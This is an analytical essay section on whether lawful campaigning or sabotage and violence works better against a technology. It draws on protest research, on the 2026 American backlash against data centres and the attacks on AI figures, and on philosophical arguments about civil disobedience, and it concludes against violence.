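Opponents of a technology can either interfere with it themselves or persuade voters, judges and officials to act. Many movements do both at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the movement produced a result. Political scientists have compared whole campaigns, and psychologists have tested how the public reacts to different tactics. The American dispute over data centres since 2024 provides another comparison, because most opponents kept to the law and a few did not.

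### Violent and non-violent campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 large campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mostly to turnout, because large, varied crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to refuse orders. The average non-violent campaign drew about 200,000 people, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that success rates had been lower since 2010, at under 34% for non-violent revolutions and 8% for violent ones.

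Some critics object to how the campaigns were classified. A campaign could count as non-violent even if some of its supporters rioted, and Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots often preceded political liberalisation in 103 non-democratic countries. The figures also leave out small campaigns, including peaceful movements that a government crushed early.

A more serious objection is that the data cover campaigns for regime change, which have different aims from campaigns against a technology. Someone who wants to stop a data centre needs a planning board to reject it, not an army to change sides. The violent campaigns in the data were mostly armed insurgencies, so they provide little evidence about the effects of property damage such as breaking a fence. The non-violent campaigns weren't necessarily lawful either. They used strikes, blockades and banned marches, often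 against governments that allowed no legal opposition. The 53% success rate therefore supports mass participation, but it doesn't show whether a movement in a democracy does better through the courts or through direct action at the site.

### The radical flank effect

A movement's militants can change how people see its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates. In a 1984 study of American civil-rights groups, he found that outside donations to moderate groups grew in the 1960s as other groups became more militant, apparently because donors wanted somebody reasonable to deal with. The effect is harmful when the public blames the whole movement for what its militants do.

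Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how a movement's radical faction affects support for its moderates in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, in only some versions. Participants supported the moderates more when it did. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. The moderates seem to have gained support because they looked less extreme by contrast, which led participants to identify with them more.

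Earlier work by two of the same researchers seems to show the opposite. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. Both results can be true, because militants can lose support for themselves while making a separate group look sensible, as long as the audience can tell the two apart. Someone who hears only that "activists" smashed something has no moderate group to compare them with.

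Evidence from real protests is similarly mixed. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But anyone in the country could have heard about the protest, so the study had no unexposed comparison group. A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may also have affected support.

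In an American survey that year by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 46% of respondents said that disruptive protests, such as blocking traffic or damaging art, reduced their support for action on climate change. Only 13% said they increased it. People are poor judges of what changes their minds, so the figures may measure annoyance more than lost support. In Germany, the research group More in Common found that approval of the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023, while activists were gluing themselves to roads. Energy prices also rose sharply in that period and the government fought over a costly heating law, so the road blockades alone can't explain the decline.

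Violent protest appears to work less well than non-violent protest. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. He estimated the effect of violent protests in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics. He found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 non-violent campaigns and found that having an armed wing alongside gave no advantage on average and tended to reduce participation.

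A militant wing is therefore most likely to help when a distinct moderate group is ready to benefit and nobody gets hurt. Even then, these experiments found only a small gain in goodwill towards an organisation, and none measured whether a government changed a law.

### Estimates of what protest added

Charlie Harrison also estimated how many percentage points protest added to the probability of other outcomes, using the same method as for the earlier Kazakhstan denuclearisation figure.

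| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's pause on modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| American bans on ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb | 1–15 |

If protests raised the chance of a German phase-out by 20 percentage points, and never made one less likely, then they changed the outcome in one of five imagined reruns of history. In the other four, Germany would have closed its reactors anyway or kept them despite the protests.

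These figures are rough. Harrison spent only a few hours reading about each case, although he examined modified crops at greater length elsewhere, and he says he may have missed important factors. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. He first treated each outcome as certain once protests had occurred, but revised this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain.

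Harrison also uses "protest" broadly, to cover public advocacy as well as demonstrations. He credits the suspension of SCoPEx, the case with his highest estimate in the table, mainly to a letter from the Saami Council and environmental groups, and no one had to physically block the balloon. His estimates therefore support the view that outsiders can stop a technology's early trials, but they don't show that physical obstruction works better than well-timed advocacy.

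### What lawful opposition did to data centres

A data centre needs land, a lot of electricity and usually the consent of a local government, so opponents have an official to persuade. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reports that there were 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. Most of them worry about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

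Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted totals for blocked and delayed data center projects. Its first report, which covered two years, found that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. The combined total for 2025 was about $156 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first three months of the year. The total for the second quarter fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion.

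These totals combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they delayed, and a billion-dollar project delayed by two months seems to add as much as a cancelled project of the same value. In the first report, stopped projects made up less than 30% of the value. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) leaves delays out of its headline, although its text says "blocked or delayed".

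Other trackers count only cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts them at more than $260 billion for the first nine months of the year. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about half of that total fell between July and September, and that about half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the firm Relae found 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the same three months, up from seven projects a year earlier. Relae's dollar figure is about half the other estimate for those months. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so the trackers have to guess or leave gaps, and they may also disagree about which cancellations were due to opposition.

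Relae's list records how each of the 16 projects was stopped. Local governments formally refused seven and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Refusals leave a public record, but withdrawals are harder to attribute to opposition because the developer may also have been short of money or electricity. *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a withdrawal in Virginia after neighbours fought the plan.

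Courts ended one of the largest data centre projects. In 2021 Prince William County, Virginia, began planning a corridor of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, and it approved the rezoning in December 2023. Residents and a preservation group sued. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in March 2026 because the county had not given proper public notice. The last remaining developer, QTS, dropped its appeal in July, according to Potomac Local's *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Opponents stopped a project worth tens of billions of dollars by challenging a procedural mistake, and they did not have to show that data centres do any harm.

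### Moratoria and elections

More than 500 American counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026, according to ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026). Some acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) mentions Harpersville, Alabama, which paused for six months after developers approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, whose moratorium runs through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in the next town, across the state line.

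States moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in the spring of 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. New York then started the first statewide moratorium, which lasts a year and covers only very large new facilities. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections and an audit of projects. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide until Congress passed safeguards, but the bill has not passed. Leading House Democrats renewed the call for a halt after the November elections, but President Trump, who could veto such a bill, has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

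On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Many of the winning measures were narrower than the bans or halts on all planned facilities that Capital B describes. Several apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law also protects many projects that already have approvals.

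Candidates who opposed data centres did well too. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium in Texas, unseated Abbott, and that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent as "the face of data centers". The issue's effect on the vote is uncertain. In September, Data Center Watch saw limited evidence that it consistently decided elections, and voters in November had many other reasons to punish the governing party.

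### Whether the buildings went elsewhere

Blocking a project delays AI only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted how many blocked projects reappeared at another site, so the evidence is indirect.

When QTS abandoned its data centre corridor in Virginia, it pointed to its other investments in the state, including $5 billion in central Virginia, according to CNA's *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia*. ABI Research, which sells advice on where to build, expects large training clusters to move to remote sites with their own power, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. Something similar has already happened in Europe. Amsterdam paused new data centres in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator later stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In 2026 the Nordic countries had 49% of the European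 capacity leased, more than twice the combined share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Cheap power and cool air would have drawn some of that business north anyway.

A company that loses a site, however, has few finished buildings to move into, because the vacant share of the world's leasable data center capacity fell from 3.5% to 1.8% in a year. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) quotes a director at the consultancy DatacenterHawk as saying that some tenants in the Asia-Pacific region pay extra for faster delivery. Even a project that finds a new site may therefore lose a year or more.

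American data center construction slowed only briefly. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to determine when foundations and steel went up. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, down from a record 11.7 in the previous quarter. But that was still 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

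Total capacity has kept growing fast, but it may have fallen behind plan. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late. Local opposition probably explains little of this. According to Cleanview, data centres opening today were decided on about two years ago. Opponents mostly defeat projects before construction starts. Shortages of grid connections and electrical equipment are likelier causes. If the cancellations of 2026 do reduce capacity, the shortfall should appear around 2028.

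The political pressure may matter more than the cancellations have so far. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned American data-centre capacity. Investors had already become a little warier before the vote. CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports that 138 funds sold out of data-centre shares between July and September while 119 bought in, but the total number of institutional holders fell by less than 1%. Owners of finished data centres may gain, because limits on new buildings protect them from competition and let them charge higher rents.

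### The attacks of 2026

A few people took direct action instead of waiting for planning boards. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and days later someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack. In July attackers damaged a building site in Amsterdam, and in September intruders ransacked an AI laboratory.

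None of these attacks is known to have delayed AI noticeably. The Amsterdam developer reported no delay. Developers have reasons to play down such damage, but a building site can usually absorb a few lost days. It is unclear how much time the laboratory lost, but even if it lost months, its competitors kept working, so the technology would have been delayed much less. An attack on somebody's home could delay a building only by frightening officials or staff into giving up, as ETA's murders probably did at Lemóniz, and there is no sign of that here.

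The effect on opinion is harder to measure. In August, four months after the shooting, 75% of Americans in a Heatmap Pro and Embold Research poll said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, Americans had been about evenly split. The April attacks did not ruin the cause, but they probably did not help it much either, since bills were rising and hundreds of groups were campaigning throughout. Opponents of data centres also already had a majority, so they had little to gain from seeming moderate compared with a gunman.

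Groups worried about AI itself are smaller and more exposed. PauseAI, which campaigns lawfully for a halt to the most advanced AI, condemned the firebombing but also had to answer questions about the suspect, who had reportedly joined its public chat server. Altman responded to the attack by asking people to tone down their rhetoric about AI. The radical flank effect works against a small movement when it has to use its brief public attention to explain that it is not violent.

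Attacks also give companies a reason to spend more on guards, though they can easily afford it. The £2.2 million it took to guard the wheat trial at Rothamsted would add less than 1% to the cost of the data centre Amazon dropped in Virginia. Secrecy may be a more important effect. A laboratory that fears intruders has good reason to hide where its staff work and admit fewer outsiders, which would also make it harder for journalists and independent evaluators to do their work.

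The moratoria had other causes. Officials who adopted them cited power, water, land and the lack of rules, and some of the largest policy changes came from elections and lawsuits. If the shooting in Indianapolis affected officials elsewhere at all, it could just as easily have made them less willing to be seen giving in.

The comparison is not quite fair to direct action, because more than 800 groups took part in the lawful campaign and only a handful of people carried out the attacks. Four incidents can't show what a mass campaign of peaceful blockades would have achieved. But lawful opponents could recruit openly and, unlike the attackers, could press counties to refuse permits. A refused permit is harder for a developer to overcome than damage it can repair.

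### Whether fewer data centres would make AI safer

Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, is among those who doubt that stopping data centres serves AI safety at all. One reason for doubt is the size of the effect. Cleanview estimates that the data centres American developers started building in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Heatmap's figure for cancellations, $260 billion, is about a fifth of the combined total. If, for illustration, opponents removed a fifth of the compute that AI developers would otherwise have had, and the total doubles every year, the time lost would depend on how much of the blocked capacity developers rebuild elsewhere.

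| Share of blocked capacity rebuilt elsewhere | Remaining shortfall | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 4 months |
| Half | 10% | 2 months |
| Three quarters | 5% | 1 month |
| Nine tenths | 2% | 11 days |

These estimates of the delay are probably too high, because one year's cancellations equal only a fraction of the compute in use, and developers announce many projects they would never have built. But a moratorium also deters developers from proposing projects, and lists of cancellations omit those. If the nine states do stop building, the shortfall could grow well beyond any in the table.

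A shortage of compute may also hurt customers more than it slows AI research. Data centres train new AI systems, but they also run existing ones for customers and handle ordinary business such as video and online shopping. A company short of capacity can raise prices or limit customers' use and keep its best chips for research. Development of the most advanced systems, which worry safety campaigners most, could be the last to slow down.

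Relocation could make oversight harder. If training moves from the United States to the Gulf, negotiators of a later treaty would have more governments to persuade, and inspectors would have more places to check. A company forced to build on a remote site with its own power plant would also be harder for neighbours to watch.

The two groups of opponents want different things as well. A household that objects to a higher electricity bill may stop objecting if the developer pays for the new power lines, which Virginia and other places have begun to require. Meta has agreed to pay for a large power supply in Louisiana, and the utility says the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Such deals could end much of the opposition, and might even speed up construction, without making any AI system safer.

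Compute is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can monitor and limit, and people who want an international pause need voters who believe that a boom can be slowed. The campaign against data centres has produced many such voters. A politician who wins on a promise to pause construction may be more willing to consider safety rules later, though perhaps only if someone explains why electricity bills and dangerous AI are separate problems.

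The data-centre groups were so effective because a town can refuse a building permit. Campaigners who want to stop the training of a dangerous system lack that advantage, since no American authority has to approve a training run. They would first have to persuade a legislature to require approval. Blocking new data centres would not stop a system from being trained in an existing one.

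## Whether obstruction, sabotage and violence can be justified

Whether a tactic works does not settle whether it is justified. ETA's murders probably helped to stop a reactor at Lemóniz, but that does not justify them, and a sit-in that achieves nothing may wrong nobody. Success matters most when people defend a seriously harmful act by saying it will prevent greater harm. That defence fails if the technology would arrive just as soon anyway.

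### Blockade, damage and violence against people

People often use the word "violence" for three different acts: obstructing work with a non-violent blockade, destroying or disabling property, and injuring, killing or threatening people. An attack on somebody's home belongs in the third category, even if only the building burns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives two reasons why many people count property damage as violence. Classical liberals saw property as an extension of its owner, and people who smash things may go on to hurt someone. Some philosophers put property damage in a category of its own. Others call it non-violent if it is minor and clearly related to the protest, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. The meaning of the act also matters, so burning one's own draft card is different from burning a cross to frighten a Black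 family.

These categories are a poor guide to how much harm an act does. A lawful strike by ambulance workers can hurt more people than a broken window, and so can a blockade of a main road. A blockade puts pressure on its target as well as trying to persuade it. Martin Luther King came to think that appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power".

### Rawls's conditions

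The best-known account of justified law-breaking in a democracy comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. Rawls had in mind a nearly just society that still commits some serious wrongs. People who practise civil disobedience there break the law openly and accept the legal consequences, which helps to convince the majority that they are sincere. He sets three conditions:

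- they protest against a substantial and clear injustice, preferably a denial of basic liberties or fair opportunity;
- they have already made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed;
- if many groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they limit their combined law-breaking so that it does not undermine a just constitution.

He allows exceptions in extreme cases, and adds that protesters must also consider injury to innocent third parties.

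Opponents of a technology have trouble meeting the first condition. Rawls would leave most economic questions to ordinary politics, because the answers depend on speculative theory, masses of statistics and "plain hunch". Forecasts about AI depend on all three. Ronald Dworkin objected to anti-nuclear civil disobedience on similar grounds, because it rested on a judgement about policy rather than justice, but Robert Goodin replied that the line between the two is arbitrary. Goodin has a point, since a company that exposed everyone to a serious risk of death without their consent would be doing something worse than setting an unfair price. But that risk has to be forecast, and people disagree about whether it exists, whereas anyone could see that a bus was segregated.

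Rawls holds that a group that will probably fail may be unwise to use its right to disobey, but does not lose that right. This is reasonable for an open appeal to the public, where the protesters bear most of the burden, but much less so for acts that mainly burden others. Rawls leaves obstruction and other militant action outside his theory, saying only that they are sometimes justified. A brief blockade meant to make the public reconsider can fit his account, but one meant to stop work for as long as possible fits it badly.

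### Delmas's defence of uncivil disobedience

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that people sometimes have a duty to break the law, and that they need not always do so civilly. Philosophers have based the duty to obey the law on justice, fairness, the duty to help people in danger, and membership of a political community. Delmas argues that, under unjust conditions, each can require disobedience instead. She counts secret, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive acts as "uncivil" disobedience. She told NU Political Review (*All About Incivility*, 2019) that critics use the usual standards of civility to discredit all kinds of dissent.

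Delmas does not defend every act of this kind. According to Greenwood-Reeves's (2019) review, *Candice Delmas*, she holds that resisters must respect other people's lives, bodily integrity, equal standing and fundamental rights, and must do no more harm than necessary. He thinks these limits might rule out violence against people in most circumstances but allow some sabotage of property.

One of Delmas's examples of uncivil activism is a French group of more than 6,000 people who have vowed to destroy genetically modified crops. The group is a difficult case for her theory, which starts from wrongs that many people would recognise, such as racial discrimination. Growing a modified crop is not obviously such a wrong. The activists have to show that it harms or cheats somebody, and the evidence that eating such crops damages health is very weak. They may have better arguments about the power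 of seed companies, but destroying a university's experiment does little to reduce that power.

People who decide for themselves what their duty is will make mistakes, some of them serious. According to Greenwood-Reeves, Delmas answers that a sincere and informed judgement, even an imperfect one, is better than unthinking obedience. This is convincing when someone shelters a migrant, but less so when someone destroys another person's work, because other people then suffer from any mistake.

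### Malm's case for property damage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish climate activist and scholar, defends sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2024) summarises his view that conventional campaigning is not enough and that activists should also take direct action against targets chosen as examples. He approves, for instance, of a campaign that disabled SUVs in wealthy parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why.

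Malm accepts that property damage is a form of violence, but he thinks it far less serious than violence against people, which he rejects for the climate movement. A reader of Crooked Timber's *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022) asked why anyone should concede that property damage is violence. Malm argues that governments have known about the danger for decades, that peaceful protest has not stopped new investment in fossil fuels, and that earlier movements won partly by destroying property. The suffragettes are one of his main examples.

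Malm's critics doubt both his account of past movements and his prediction that sabotage would work. William Scheuerman, in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, says that Malm describes non-violent protest unfairly and leaves central ideas unexplained. Battistoni (2022), in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, finds it "oddly comforting" to suppose that sabotage would succeed where existing movements have failed. *Is sabotage needed to save the Earth?* accepts Malm's argument against fatalism but finds several shortcomings in his case for sabotage. The suffragettes are weak evidence that militancy works. They suspended their militant campaign when war broke out in 1914, and Parliament first gave some women the vote in 1918. Their militancy may have helped, but the war, the lawful suffragists and a wider reform of voting also contributed.

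Even so, Malm has an advantage that opponents of AI lack, because each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere does a little good. A climate saboteur could therefore in principle achieve something without stopping the whole industry. How much depends on how far other producers replace the lost fuel. If they replace 80% of it, a fifth of the reduction remains, and that has to be weighed against the damage, the danger and any loss of public support. Crooked Timber adds that people who reject Malm's methods are still obliged to take some effective action for the cause.

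### The usual tests

Writers on just war and on civil disobedience use overlapping tests, which also serve for judging an attempt to stop a technology.

| Test | What it asks | The difficulty with a technology |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Does the act oppose a serious wrong? | The harm is often only a forecast |
| Last resort | Have lawful means failed? | A legislature may simply not have decided yet |
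| Proportion | Is the harm done smaller than the harm prevented? | A tiny chance of a vast disaster can seem to outweigh anything |
| Prospect of success | Will the act actually prevent the harm? | Somebody else may build the technology |
| Accountability | Will the people responsible answer for it? | Secret saboteurs mean to avoid this |

The test of proportion is easy to abuse. If human extinction means the loss of eight billion lives, then lowering its chance by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives on paper. A person could use such sums to excuse almost any crime. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether a particular crime would lower the risk or raise it, so the most important number in this seemingly precise calculation is invented.

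The postponement argument bears on an act's prospect of success, because an act that changes nothing cannot be justified by its goal. But an act that only delays a technology can still pass this test, since people can benefit from the delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that protesters who delay the felling of a forest protect it for a while, even if they eventually lose.

An act can also delay a technology and still make matters worse. In the earlier illustration, safety work at *r* = 0.1 steadily reduced a 10% chance of disaster. If the whole field lost a month, that chance would fall by about 0.08 percentage points. If a safety law would halve the risk, and an attack cut the law's chance of passing from 30% to 28%, the attack would add 0.1 points of risk, more than the month's delay would remove. An attack on one company would also delay the whole field by much less than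 a month.

The more harm an act does, the more its defenders have to prove. Protesters who sit peacefully in a doorway can say they were making an appeal, even if no one listened. But someone who destroys a laboratory and fails to prevent the disaster they feared has done the damage without achieving the benefit that was meant to justify it.

### Yudkowsky's argument from futility

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments ban it. Some of his opponents say that anyone who believes this must favour violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies that unlawful violence would not prevent the disaster. He wrote the essay after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, which he condemned.

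A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world, so a ban has to work everywhere. If the head of an AI company tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him. If a company closed, other companies would hire its researchers and buy its chips. If one researcher never made a discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. All of this is true however desperate someone is to stop the technology.

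Yudkowsky contrasts AI with coal, where stopping one power station leaves the world slightly cooler. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome, not save 5% of the people. The delay would also be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, losing 5% of them would add about three months to a ten-year project, assuming nobody replaces them.

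He accepts some uses of force. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and ignored every warning, the treaty's members would destroy the centre with conventional weapons. He thinks this differs morally from an attack by an individual because people can learn the rules in advance and avoid force by obeying them. One reader objected that states can be unpredictable too, and that Parliament had the better claim to be upholding the law when it fought Charles I. The objection is fair, but it does little to justify attacking a company in a country with elections and working courts.

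Yudkowsky also compares violence against AI developers with killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Some people who share his conclusion think he dismisses the temptation too quickly, because fear might drive people out of a field even if no single researcher is essential. But they argue that violence could have this effect only if a great many people conspired in secret. Campaigners for a treaty can recruit openly and start with smaller laws, so even a very ambitious treaty looks easier to achieve.

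### Whether the same argument defeats a treaty

If another company can take over the work of one that saboteurs damage, another country can presumably take over the work of one that signs a treaty. Yudkowsky can therefore make this argument against sabotage and still favour a treaty only if the treaty covers everyone who could do the work. He accepts this. When supporters of an American moratorium on data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a data centre abroad would be just as dangerous. They later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar safeguards.

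That change illustrates an advantage of law over sabotage. Legislators can extend a rule to cover substitutes, and one country can make its own restraint conditional on another's, whereas a saboteur cannot bind the remaining competitors. A national law may therefore be worth passing as a step towards a wider agreement, even if it does little by itself.

Critics who agree with him about violence doubt that the wider agreement would work. They point out that North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway, and that Russia invaded Ukraine despite promising in 1994 to respect its borders. Leaders knew that a nuclear war would ruin both sides, but many think the first country to build superintelligence would win. Better algorithms could also reduce the need for the chips that inspectors would count. A treaty might then restrain only honest countries and let secretive dictatorships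 take the lead.

Some of these points are weaker than the critics suppose. North Korea took 21 years from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test, which is a long delay if people use the time well. A secret AI project large enough to matter would be hard to hide, at least while training takes so much compute. The critics are more convincing about motives. A government that expects to win the race will refuse to sign a treaty, or will cheat on it, until it believes that nobody can win.

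Doubts about treaties do not strengthen the case for sabotage. If no treaty can bind every developer, private attacks cannot stop every developer either, and they also harm people. Yudkowsky's argument against violence can be right even if he is too hopeful about treaties.

### How violence could add to the danger

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists eighteen reasons to expect violence against AI developers to increase the risk from AI. Governments and companies might become more secretive, and companies might treat worried employees as potential threats. Leaders might hurry out of fear, and cautious people might avoid the field. China's government would probably refuse to deal with any movement it associated with violence, making a treaty less likely.

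Most of these eighteen reasons are predictions without much evidence, and they overlap, so together they are weaker than their number suggests. The author admits having left out the best case for the other side, for fear that someone would quote it out of context. A reader objected that the list deals mainly with attacks on people and hardly considers attacks on equipment. But even military attacks on compute gained only a few years in the model described earlier, and private saboteurs have far fewer resources than a state.

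Two groups that campaign against advanced AI, PauseAI and Stop AI, both forbid violence but differ on breaking the law. PauseAI keeps its protests lawful. Stop AI accepts civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and let the police arrest them. In November 2025, Stop AI said it had expelled a member who had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police about him. A group cannot control everyone who shares its fears, but a clear rule against violence gives its members a reason to act early when somebody talks about breaking it.

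Stop AI's blockades do fairly well on accountability and proportion, since the protesters stay to face a court and the company loses little. They do not noticeably delay AI, so they have to be justified by the attention they draw to a danger. They are less clearly a last resort, because opponents of data centres were winning votes and lawsuits in 2026. Stop AI could answer that those victories concerned electricity and land, and that Congress has still not limited the training of dangerous systems.

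### Objections that do not depend on success

Even if an attack would delay a dangerous technology, it could still be wrong because of whom it harms. Damage to a building can kill a cleaner or a firefighter, and an attack on a company's computers may harm patients if hospitals also rely on them. These people have not agreed to bear the risk, and most have no part in the decision that the attacker opposes.

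Self-defence ordinarily requires an immediate threat, no authority able to deal with it, and force that would avert it, so it does not justify attacking a technology's developers. An AI researcher's work poses a disputed danger at an unknown date. The company, its regulators and its legislature can still change course, and other researchers would continue the work after an attack. Even if a researcher is wrong to do the work, that does not entitle a stranger to injure them.

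A separate objection is that people who use force to overrule a law, or the absence of one, bypass democratic authority and claim a power they would not grant their opponents. Defenders of disobedience reply that democracies often ignore minorities, foreigners and future generations, and that no electorate voted to let a few companies build superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how disobedience can serve democracy by putting a neglected issue on the agenda. This defence works well for an open blockade, which leaves the majority free to decide, but less well for secret sabotage, which tries to settle the matter without them.

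Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who values it most decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value. This can happen even if everyone is intelligent and well-meaning.

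Suppose an action would do 10 units of harm, and each person estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the action would do good.

| People who could act | Chance that at least one acts, if each may act alone | Chance that a majority favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
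| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 20 | 97% | Under 0.01% |

Real people share information and prejudices, so their errors are not independent and a majority can be badly wrong. Still, a rule that allowed sabotage whenever someone sincerely believed a technology to be dangerous would let the most frightened person overrule everyone else. In 2020 people damaged dozens of phone masts in Britain. Some apparently did so because they believed that 5G helped to spread the coronavirus, and they could have used this rule to justify the damage.

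The unilateralist's curse also applies to developers. If ten companies can each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Campaigners can fairly complain about this, but a saboteur also acts unilaterally and gives no one else a say. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people who could act alone should share their reasons, give weight to others' restraint, or defer to a group or institution. A regulator with authority over every company would restrain the most optimistic ones in a way that no lone opponent can.

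### Where the positions still differ

In a working democracy, none of these positions supports violence against people to stop a technology. Rawls excludes it from civil disobedience, Delmas's limits rule it out in nearly all cases, and Malm rejects it for his own movement. Yudkowsky and the AI groups reject it too. This agreement covers only violence by private actors, since enforcing Yudkowsky's treaty might kill people in a country that ignored every warning.

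They disagree most about property damage. Malm and Delmas would allow some damage that Yudkowsky and PauseAI would not, and Rawls does not make clear whether minor damage can count as non-violent. Part of the disagreement is about principle, such as how much respect people owe to laws they think unjust, and part depends on the technology. Sabotage is easier to defend if it prevents a definite harm, endangers nobody and hits something the owner cannot easily replace. Private attacks on AI companies are unlikely to meet all three conditions, and even an attack that did would leave the public out of the decision.

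PauseAI and Stop AI take different views of blockades. PauseAI wants politicians to be able to meet with it without embarrassment, while Stop AI thinks the danger calls for more than permitted marches. Both positions can be reasonable, since a peaceful blockade does limited harm and the protesters stay to answer for it. The groups could still disagree about whether a blockade wins more support than it loses, which is a question about public opinion rather than morality.
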